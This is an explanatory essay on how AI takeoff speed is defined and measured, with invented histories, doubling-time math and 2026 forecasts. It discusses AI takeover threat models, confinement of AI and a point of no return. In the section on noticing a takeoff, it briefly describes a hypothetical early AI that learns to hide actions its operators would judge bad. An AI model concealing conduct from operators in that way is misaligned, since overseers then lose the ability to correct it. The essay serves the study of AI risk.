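# How the speed of an AI takeoff is defined, and how the definitions depend on the observer's reference point

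## What a takeoff is and what its speed is measured against

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest influence to AI that transforms or dominates the world. Nobody knows how quickly this would happen, and writers describe the possibilities as hard or soft, fast or slow, and continuous or discontinuous. A transition lasting years may give people time to notice and correct a design flaw in an early system, which they probably would not have if it took days. But these terms are based on different measures, so the same takeoff can fit both terms in a pair, such as fast and slow.

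In a hypothetical history, the world economy has grown roughly 3 percent a year for decades, doubling about every 24 years. Then AI begins to raise output.

| Stretch of the invented history | Years the doubling takes | World output at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI matters | 24 | 1 |
| Years 1 to 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Years 7 to 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Year 12 | 1 | 16 |

The takeoff in the table can be called fast or slow, depending on what its speed is measured against. It is fast compared with earlier growth and with the pace of lawmaking. The economy quadruples in the last two years, which would have taken 48 years at the old pace, and a parliament that needs three years to pass a law could not respond in that time. But anyone who read the economic statistics had a decade of warning. The economy also completed a doubling in four years before it first doubled in one, which meets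 the criterion for a slow takeoff that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018.

*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, from AI Impacts, defines takeoff as a change in influence, in which AI goes from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. It adds that the criteria for whether this has happened are generally ambiguous. The reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines takeoff mostly as a change in ability. The takeoff begins when an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as versatile as a person) crosses some threshold, often "human-level", and ends when the system is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization.

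### Where the labels come from

The vocabulary of takeoff goes back at least to a September 1998 email debate about the "singularity", Vernor Vinge's word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the harder-to-understand progress that would follow. Yudkowsky (1998) remarked that enhancing human brains has "a relatively long takeoff time", because technology must first improve minds and the minds must then improve the technology, whereas AI would do both in one step. A few days later, Vinge (1998) listed three possibilities for planning purposes: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognize), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He didn't say how long either kind of takeoff would last.

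The durations used to define a hard takeoff have changed over time. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives "days or hours". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) gave perhaps 100 hours and added that a hard takeoff comes "without obvious precursors", while a soft takeoff takes years and even its beginning and end may be "a matter of debate". LessWrong's entry now counts a takeoff of minutes, days or months as hard. A three-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition but not by Yudkowsky's or Vinge's. Vinge's definition also combines a short duration with a lack of warning, but a takeoff can be short and still come with plenty of warning, as in the last two years of the invented history.

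"Fast" and "slow" are more confusing, because they have been used for two different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used them in 2014 for spans of calendar time, with fast meaning minutes to days. Christiano then used "slow" for a pattern of growth, and a takeoff with that pattern may finish earlier than a "fast" one. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Arnold admits to having long misheard the term as a claim about calendar time. Arnold weakly expects the gradual kind to be quicker, since AI would be contributing to AI research all along instead of only near the end. Arnold suggests saying "smooth" and "sharp", or going back to "soft" and "hard". "Continuous" and "discontinuous" are meant to draw the same contrast, between progress that follows its earlier trend and progress that leaps ahead of it. One reader replied that no pair of words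 is informative enough, because one person's "slow" is more than ten years and another's is more than six months.

### Five choices inside a statement of speed

Anyone who calls a takeoff fast has made five choices, often without saying so: what quantity to measure, where to start and stop measuring, which clock to use, what earlier rate of change (the baseline) to compare with, and the date and position from which to look. If changing one of these choices changes the label while the events stay the same, the label partly describes that choice.

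It has been unclear which quantity to measure for as long as these terms have been in use. In the 1998 debate, the economist Hanson (1998) read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors that do the thinking, and asked what "progress" meant. If it meant what economists usually measure, such as growth in world product, the claim fitted history badly. Growth sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, though human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Over the following century, computers became vastly faster, but the growth rate hardly changed.

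One way to avoid ambiguity is to define takeoff speed by a single quantity. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) defines it as the rate at which the AI systems' intelligence changes, regardless of what people perceive. The paper concludes from this that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one if the systems are correctly designed, a claim that would make almost no sense if "hard" measured disruption. Another way is to name two quantities separately. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the researcher Tom Davidson's model, distinguishes capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI improves) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effect on the world grows).

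Adding one event to the invented history shows the difference. On the first day of year 11, a laboratory finishes an AI that matches human researchers, and nine days later it has one far beyond any human being. The takeoff is fast by Bostrom's durations, which measure capability, but still slow by Christiano's test, which measures output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that the two definitions can diverge in this way when capabilities jump inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems.

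The length of a takeoff depends just as much on the chosen start and end points. The same history lasts twelve years if the takeoff begins when AI first lifts growth, and nine days if it runs from the human-level system to the superhuman one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff that begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, which takes 18 months when development goes at full speed. A different first milestone would change that figure even if AI developed at the same pace. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra notes that people who forecast AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder kind of system in mind. They therefore start counting earlier, which exaggerates the length of the takeoff they seem to predict.

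Time can be measured in units other than calendar years. In the invented history, output doubles twice in years 1 to 10 and twice more in years 11 and 12. If time is measured in doublings, these two periods are equally long and growth does not speed up. To a mind that runs a hundred times as fast as a human one, the last two years would feel like two hundred years.

The effect of the baseline is easier to spot. The doubling in year 11 is 24 times as fast as the doublings before AI mattered, but only four times as fast as the one just before it. The larger figure measures how far the world has moved from its ordinary condition, while the smaller one measures how sudden the change in year 11 was.

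How fast a takeoff seems also depends on the observer. In 1998, Vinge thought one route to superhuman intelligence was likely to bring a very "gentle" takeoff. This was the "Metaman" scenario, named after a book by Gregory Stock, and Vinge linked it with the idea that the internet might come alive. He recalled that at an AI conference in 1982, an audience member had said this version happened centuries ago. The objection is fair, because if a takeoff is gentle enough, people who live after it may see as normal what would have astonished people who lived before it. The observer's position also matters. An engineer in the invented laboratory sees the nine days as they pass, while someone who follows only the output figures sees nothing unusual until months later.

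### Doubling times, constant and shrinking

Much of the argument uses doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy example of automated factories that can build more automated factories. If the factories only built more factories, their number would double every two years. If three quarters of them build factories and the rest make other goods, their number grows by a factor of 1.75 in two years, so it doubles about every two and a half years.

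As long as those proportions hold, the factories grow exponentially. Even when the absolute amounts become enormous, the percentage added each year stays the same, so the doubling time is constant. With a doubling time of *T* years, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. At 3 percent growth a year, *T* is a little over 23 years.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before some finite date. The simplest formula is *Y* = *C*/(*D* − *t*), where *Y* is the growing quantity, *D* is that date and *C* is a constant. *Y* doubles whenever the remaining time halves. With 16 years left, the next doubling takes 8 years, the one after it 4, then 2, then 1.

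| Doubling | Exponential: years taken | Exponential: years elapsed | Hyperbolic: years taken | Hyperbolic: years elapsed | Size reached in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Second | 20 | 40 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Third | 20 | 60 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Fourth | 20 | 80 | 1 | 15 | 16 |

The formula implies infinitely many doublings in the sixteenth year. No real economy can do that, so a hyperbola can describe at most a period of history before some limit takes over. The hyperbolic column counts as slow under Christiano's test because it has a four-year doubling before its one-year doubling, even though its growth rate approaches infinity at a known date.

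Davidson's model contains a feedback loop that could shorten the doubling time of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year). Better AI automates more tasks, which raises its economic impact and attracts more investment. Automation also speeds up hardware progress and makes computing cheaper. Both effects lead to still better AI. Economists disagree about whether growth will become extremely rapid. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds support in the economic literature for the plausibility of hyperbolic growth, but also reports that William Nordhaus puts growth rates of 20 percent a century or more away and that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.9 percent to US output over ten years. If they are right, there may be no takeoff in output to classify, regardless of how AI capability changes.

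### Takeoff speed and timelines

The speed of a takeoff is different from its date, though people often confuse them. The AI Impacts glossary defines an AI timeline as an expectation about how much time will pass before important AI events, especially the advent of human-level AI. Takeoff speed concerns what happens around and after such an event. Hanson had already separated the two in 1998 when discussing Vinge's view that superhuman AI would arrive within a few decades and that the world would then be transformed beyond easy imagining within a few years. A person could accept either claim and reject the other.

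Cotra separates the speed of a takeoff from its start date by supposing that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers, then asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology would make in each calendar year. On the fast view, unfathomably superhuman AI follows within months and soon delivers technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback becomes strong only after AI also automates the physical work of making chips and machines, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Many sceptics about the danger accept the date but expect research to go only modestly faster or to keep its present pace. Cotra grants that speed and start date are linked in practice, since people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later start.

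A takeoff can be short even if timelines are long. A reader of Arnold's essay gave an example in which the first transformative AI needs 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations and superintelligence needs 10^34. Computing on that scale may be far off, which would make timelines long. But superintelligence needs only about three times as much computing as transformative AI, and growing budgets might cover the difference in a year, so the takeoff would be smooth and short.

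Mixing up the two questions can make it unclear whether a slow takeoff brings AI's impact sooner or later. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually place AI's large impact later than their opponents do, counting from the present. They place it earlier only relative to the moment when superintelligence is within reach. Both orderings can be true at once, so "sooner" is ambiguous unless the speaker gives the starting point.

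### Relative and still measurable

Takeoff speed can depend on the observer's reference point without being a matter of taste. A train that passes a platform at 100 kilometres an hour moves at only 20 relative to a car driving beside it at 80. The passenger in the car and the person on the platform don't disagree, because each can work out the other's figure by adding or subtracting 80. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* lists the speed of a passing train among the things that depend on the observer, with a footnote about how fast you were going when you measured it, but its entry for "hard takeoff" has no such footnote.

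Some of the five choices have an equally good conversion. Anyone with the table of the invented history can turn "24 times as fast" into "four times as fast", or calendar years into doublings. Once the events have happened, converting between pairs of milestones requires only their dates. Converting capability into output is much harder because it requires a theory of how quickly firms, governments and physical industry put a new ability to use, and forecasters disagree about that theory.

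## Calendar time between two milestones

One way to measure the speed of a takeoff is to count the time between two milestones. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* counts from when a machine reaches human-level intelligence to when one reaches "strong superintelligence", a level above the combined capability of human civilization. In Bostrom's scheme, which *Superintelligence 6* summarizes for a reading group, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months to years, and a slow one takes decades to centuries. These ranges have gaps, so a takeoff of five weeks fits none of them.

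Bostrom divides time this way because people could do different things in each case. Over decades, they could adapt. Over months, they could respond but would have little time to test different approaches or solve difficult coordination problems. The chapter summary *Superintelligence* (2020) quotes Bostrom on the fast case, which takes minutes or days: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The outcome would then depend entirely on preparations people had already made.

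Bostrom also has an equation for the pace of improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI supplies most of the effort, the effort grows with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and hyperbolically if recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles.

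How long a takeoff lasts depends on the distance between the two milestones as well as the pace of progress. Suppose a system's intelligence, on some agreed scale, doubles every ten days after it reaches human level. If strong superintelligence is one doubling away, the takeoff lasts ten days and is fast. If it is ten doublings away, the takeoff lasts 100 days and is moderate.

### How much time is enough, and for whom

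Some writers define a hard takeoff as one that leaves people no opportunity to intervene. This definition directly addresses Bostrom's concern and avoids arguments over whether a three-month takeoff is hard or soft. But the label depends on who would intervene and how quickly they can act.

A ten-week takeoff is soft for an engineer who may need only minutes to stop a training run after noticing a problem. It is hard for a legislature, which usually needs more than ten weeks to pass a law. A company may need several weeks to investigate and agree on a halt, so whether the takeoff is soft or hard for the company depends on how early the investigation starts.

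Responses also differ in when people have to begin them. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, name governments, companies, universities, funding bodies, civil society and AI researchers as possible actors. Their options include a board that reviews risky research, which might need an international treaty before it could cover projects abroad, and confinement, which restricts an AI's effect on the world through its hardware or software. Confinement could work even in a takeoff of minutes, because engineers would have built the restrictions beforehand. An intervention-based definition must therefore specify whether earlier preparations count, because good confinement could make almost any takeoff soft if they do.

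The time available to respond can also shrink while the gap between two competitors stays the same. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. If the second country secretly broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, because both countries would have kept adding computing power. In Gan's example, the agreement can deter cheating at a cost both countries would accept only while catching up would take at least 6.89 months, which is the case until month 18.9. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a government that has enough time to respond in the first month of a pause could have too little by the twentieth.

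People can also create time to respond. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time". The signatories think the world lacks the technical and governance tools for this, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. If a government gained such tools, a takeoff that would have been hard for it could become soft, even if the underlying technology stayed the same.

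The delay a measure causes can differ greatly from how long the measure lasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. By contrast, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this figure somewhat underestimates the delay.

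People cannot use the time before they notice that a takeoff has begun. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities appear in the late 2020s. A legislature that checks once a year could lose most of the first 12 months of an 18-month takeoff before learning of it. People may also misread what they notice. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky imagines an early AI that has partly learned to avoid actions its operators would recognize as bad. He expects the operators to be pleased, although the same tendency in a more capable system would be alarming.

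For someone who has to respond, then, the useful start point is the first evidence that would persuade them to act. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* considers a similar start point when it explains why speed matters. It asks how much time there will be between clear evidence of the risk and the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to change the outcome. This is also calendar time between two milestones, but its start depends on what people know and believe as well as on what AI can do.

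### Why "human-level" may mark the end

Bostrom's start point has a different problem, which is that there may never be a moment when it makes sense to call AI "human-level". Baumann raises this doubt in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, on the premise that AI will have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people. Machines had already surpassed people at chess and Go but still tended to lack common sense. AI systems may also differ from people in speed, reliability and how easily they can be copied.

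The next premise is that human-level AI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Under this definition, AI reaches human level only when its weakest ability does. Its stronger abilities will probably have kept improving in the meantime, so by the time AI matches people at everything, it will already be far ahead of them at most things. Baumann concludes that human-level AI marks the end of the transition to powerful AI.

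An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each ability doubles every year on a scale where people score 100, and AI's best ability reaches 100 in 2030 and its worst in 2036. AI becomes human-level by the usual definition in 2036, when its best ability is already at 6,400. Someone who measured the takeoff from that point would miss six years in which AI overtook people at one kind of work after another. The rest of the takeoff might look very fast, mainly because they started measuring so late.

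Baumann allows that the argument would fail if AI and human abilities turned out to be much more alike than he expects. It is also weaker where an ability has a ceiling, since an AI that already adds columns of figures without error can't get much better at it. And Bostrom's end point is far above any individual person, so much could still happen after the last weakness disappears. The objection therefore shows that reaching "human-level" is a poor marker of when AI begins to matter, but it still makes sense to ask how long the rest of the rise would take.

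Baumann suggests instead measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to go from, say, 10 percent of the world's economic activity to 90 percent. This measure works whether powerful AI is a single machine or many systems spread across the economy. The 50 percent mark could also serve as a new definition of "human-level", though Baumann admits this would be an unusual use of the term.

Suppose AI starts with one unit of output out of ten, and its output doubles every year while the rest of the economy stays at nine units. AI reaches half of the economy when it produces nine units, after about 3.2 years, and 90 percent when it produces 81 units, about 3.2 years later. Baumann proposes comparing the time from 10 to 50 percent with the time from 50 to 90 percent, because if the second is shorter, AI's growth relative to the rest of the economy is speeding up.

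It isn't always clear what should count towards AI's share. Baumann would leave out ordinary software and automation, which requires judging when a system is autonomous. People and AI systems may also work together so closely that their contributions are hard to separate, although Baumann thinks people can do this reasonably well by intuition. If a large share came mostly from new tasks that people could never have done, it wouldn't mean that AI had displaced anyone.

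Falling prices can also keep AI's share of the economy well below the 10 percent mark, even if AI does an enormous amount of work. If AI takes over half of the world's work at a hundredth of the old price, and people buy the same amount as before, spending on that half falls from 50 units to 0.5, and AI's share of the economy is only about 1 percent.

Because AI may also be able to do work that nobody lets it do, Baumann suggests counting the share of economic activity that AI could take over if people deployed it. Measuring this potential instead of actual use can move a milestone by decades. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment.

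### Counting the tasks that AI could do

Davidson's 2023 model avoids the price problem by giving each cognitive task a fixed weight, equal to the share of all 2020 earnings that people received for doing it. An AI that can do tasks with half the total weight scores 50 percent, however low the price of its work. The model measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. The drawback is that tasks that didn't exist in 2020 have no weight.

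The *Takeoff speeds report* defines "readily" by three conditions. Organizations must be able to profit from making the changes that would let AI do the task, they must be able to make those changes within a year if they prioritized it, and there must be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI could fully automate email only when the available computers could run enough AI systems to write more than a billion similarly useful emails a day.

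In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked, Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20 percent of them. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. In the model, the median time for it to grow that much is three years, an average increase of more than 20 times per year. Davidson expected superintelligence 1 to 12 months after AI could do all the tasks.

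Davidson acknowledges that the start and end points of such measures are fairly arbitrary. It can also be hard to know whether the starting point has been reached. In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay on Davidson's model, Scott Alexander wrote that three years would be less worrying if it were certain that AI couldn't already do 20 percent of jobs. If AI could already do that many, part of the three years had already passed.

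### Counting from an automated coder

More recent forecasts use milestones within AI research, because many forecasters expect AI to start speeding up its own development there. The main milestones come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Fully automate AI research, making the human researchers obsolete |
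| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as top human experts |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Takeoff can be measured between different pairs of these milestones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a 30 percent chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three years. The model alone gave 26 and 43 percent. Lifland's estimates were higher partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

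The 18-month takeoff in *Agreements Have a Clock* ends earlier, at Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The length is an input to the model, which Gan took from a 2026 worked example by the AI Futures Project; Gan also tried 36 months. In the 18-month version, the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half only about three. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the cumulative danger falls in those last three months, so the total length is a poor guide to how much time people would have during the most dangerous part.

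*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, starts the takeoff later. It treats the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher as part of timelines and applies "takeoff" only to what follows. The months between the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher therefore count as takeoff in Gan's model but not in METR's.

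Even a clearly defined milestone can be very hard to date. METR found that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move its forecast for the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. The parameter concerns whether the length of coding tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that depends less on this. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 takes that quantity about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. When a quantity grows this quickly, even a large disagreement about the threshold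 may hardly affect the date. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, for example, would delay the milestone by only three and a half months.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The expected dates of these milestones moved a lot during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

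Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. Lifland had previously expected the Automated Coder, a less advanced milestone, in 2030. The biggest reason for the change was a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration coming from AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. If it and the Superhuman AI Researcher both arrive in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

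A change in the pace of progress affects both when a takeoff starts and how long it lasts. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, lasting about 18 months instead of 12. By July, preliminary data suggested a pace of 75 percent, at which the takeoff would last 16 months.

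The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate in November 2026 between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that civilization needed a plan either way.

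Their reasons concern what happens after AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate that research in 2027, and expected progress to accelerate afterward, probably by a lot. Erdil doubted that better AI could keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data. Such gains could produce something like ten years of progress in six months, but Erdil thought this was only 10 to 20 percent likely over the next three years.

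Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he expected that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The gap of about 13 years between these milestones fits Baumann's picture of uneven abilities. Someone who measured from the 2027 milestone would describe Erdil's forecast as a long, gradual takeoff, but someone who started measuring near full automation might not.

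Another end point is the power to defeat existing institutions. Earlier that month, Paul Christiano estimated a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This estimate is compatible with Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which concerns the pattern of growth rather than the date.

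### Sooner than what?

Christiano's older claim that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner, also depends on the point from which "sooner" is measured. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to start transforming the economy in 2032 and superintelligence to follow in 2040, while another expects little impact until superintelligence arrives suddenly in 2030. The gradual takeoff has its impact sooner relative to superintelligence, since the impact comes eight years before it rather than at the same time. But the impact comes later when counted from 2026, after six years instead of four.

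Yudkowsky called Christiano's wording disingenuous for this reason. He adds in Yudkowsky and Christiano that the two sides can't use the date when superintelligence becomes reachable as a fixed point, because that date depends on what each side believes about how intelligence grows with more resources. On the graph Yudkowsky considers correct, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, and it peaks later. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander superimposes the two curves so that the slow one is higher at every point, and concludes that a slow takeoff is in some sense necessarily faster.

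The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a better defence of "sooner". Like Arnold, it relies on AI helping with AI research throughout a gradual takeoff, but it adds the condition that AI that can do every task needs the same amount of effective compute in both cases. If so, the gradual takeoff reaches that amount at an earlier date, and "sooner" is true even when counted from today.

But the two sides disagree about how much computing power superintelligence needs, which this defence holds fixed. Many people who expect a sudden takeoff think someone may find a new kind of AI that works much better than current methods. Superintelligence might then need far less computing power than the gradual forecast assumes, and could arrive before the earlier systems had time to change much. Christiano's claim holds if both forecasts assume the same requirement, but the forecasts people actually make differ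 on it, so Yudkowsky's objection holds for them.

### One history with three labels

Changing only the start point can put the same takeoff in any of Bostrom's categories. In the history below, the chess match is real and everything later is invented, including the arrival of strong superintelligence on 7 March 2035.

| Where the clock starts | Date | Time to strong superintelligence | Bostrom's label |
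|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion in a match | May 1997 | Almost 38 years | Slow |
| AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks | 1 March 2031 | 4 years | Moderate |
| An Automated Coder arrives | 1 September 2033 | 18 months | Moderate |
| AI matches people at the last remaining intellectual task | 1 March 2035 | 6 days | Fast |

Although the chess computer could do only one thing, the match has the same form as Bostrom's start point, except that it marks AI's first victory over people at a demanding intellectual task instead of its last. Bostrom would call only the six-day stretch the takeoff, while Baumann would consider most of the transition already over by then.

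The choice of starting milestone also affects whether people have time to respond. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law would finish a year early if it began at the 20 percent milestone, but 18 months late if it waited for the Automated Coder.

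## Growth compared with earlier growth

Christiano's four-year test compares the growth of world output with earlier growth, so it doesn't require choosing a milestone for what AI can do. Under the test, as quoted by AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if output doubles within a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one.

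For world output to double in eight years, it must grow by an average of about 9 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent, in two years about 41 percent, and in one year 100 percent. World output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, so even a four-year doubling would be far faster growth than people are used to.

Christiano chose output because he considers it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, and to raise growth to perhaps 50 percent a year. Incredibly powerful AI would then arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal.

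The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If it only had to end before the one-year doubling ended, almost any takeoff would meet the definition, because an economy that doubles in one year has more than doubled over four, provided it also grew in the previous three. AI Impacts uses the stricter reading of "before", and so does Christiano in his worked example.

A slow takeoff in this sense can be over within a few years. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano sketches a future in which successive doublings of output take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, though he has little idea when the acceleration would start. This future passes the test for a slow takeoff, even though output grows eightfold in the three and a half years after the five-year doubling. Bostrom, who reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, would call that stretch moderate.

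### When accelerating growth passes the test

How sharply can growth accelerate and still count as slow? A common model of accelerating growth gives an exact answer:

dx/dt = *a*·x^(1+*b*)

Here *x* is output, *a* sets the overall pace, and *b* sets how strongly the growth rate rises with output. Growth is exponential if *b* is zero and hyperbolic if *b* is positive. One reason *b* might be positive, according to Open Philanthropy, is that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double again faster.

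Solving the equation gives the time output takes to grow from *x* to 2*x*:

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−*b*)) / (*a*·*b*·x^*b*)

The doubling time therefore falls as x^(−*b*), so each doubling takes 2^(−*b*) times as long as the one before. With *b* = 1, each takes half as long.

Suppose a four-year doubling has just ended. The next doubling takes 4·2^(−*b*) years. If that is less than a year, a one-year doubling began before the four-year doubling was complete, and the takeoff fails. The takeoff passes if 4·2^(−*b*) is at least 1, which means *b* can be at most 2.

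The result can be checked by counting the years left before the formula reaches infinity.

| *b* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years left when the four-year doubling ends | Years left when the first one-year doubling begins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 9.7 | 3.4 | Slow |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Slow |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Boundary |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Fast |

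The same threshold applies to any pair of doublings in which one takes four times as long as the other. After a doubling of 4*n* years, the next takes 4*n*·2^(−*b*) years, which is at least *n* years when *b* is at most 2. This is true for any value of *n*, and it would also be true if *n* counted months or centuries. In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, Ege Erdil makes a related point about this kind of model, that an economist would still estimate the same exponent if the history of civilization had run a thousand times faster.

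The factor of four, however, is a choice. If a slow takeoff required only a two-year doubling before a one-year doubling, the threshold would be *b* = 1, and if it required an eight-year doubling, the threshold would be *b* = 3. Christiano has said he set the threshold roughly where a fast takeoff would break any plausible quantitative precedent in history, so the choice depends on the historical record.

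Scott Alexander argues in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the slower a takeoff people expect, the more they should work on being able to steer government and corporate policy, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance. In this model, even a takeoff at the boundary gives some warning, because growth is already about 9 percent a year when the four-year doubling starts, four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

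### When the exponent changes

The threshold of 2 depends on *a* and *b* staying constant. In the simplest scenario in Erdil's essay, they don't, because AGI arrives suddenly and the world devotes all its output to improving it. Output then doubles in about 70 days, and the formula reaches infinity after about eight months. These figures imply that *b* is only about 0.5, well inside the slow range. But if the economy had been doubling about every 20 years until then, the takeoff is fast, because AGI's arrival suddenly raises the overall pace of growth.

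Erdil thinks this scenario is biased towards a fast takeoff. The world couldn't spend all its output on AI, because the price of chips and other inputs would rise. Some of his figures were also rough, and the researcher Gwern Branwen objected that he had greatly overestimated the cost of training GPT-3, an early language model.

In a more gradual version, the exponent rises over time as AI takes over more tasks. Erdil's simulations of this version produced slow takeoffs in some runs and fast ones in others. An eight-year doubling came before a two-year doubling more often than a four-year doubling came before a one-year doubling, which he hadn't expected. He gave the first sequence a 75 percent chance and the second a 50 percent chance.

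The two versions can give different results. Suppose an accelerating economy doubles in eight years, then in four, then in six months. It passes the eight-year version because the doubling after the eight-year one takes four years, but it fails the four-year version because the doubling after the four-year one takes only six months. Christiano introduced the eight-year version with the word "similarly", but the two are equivalent only if the acceleration follows the same law throughout.

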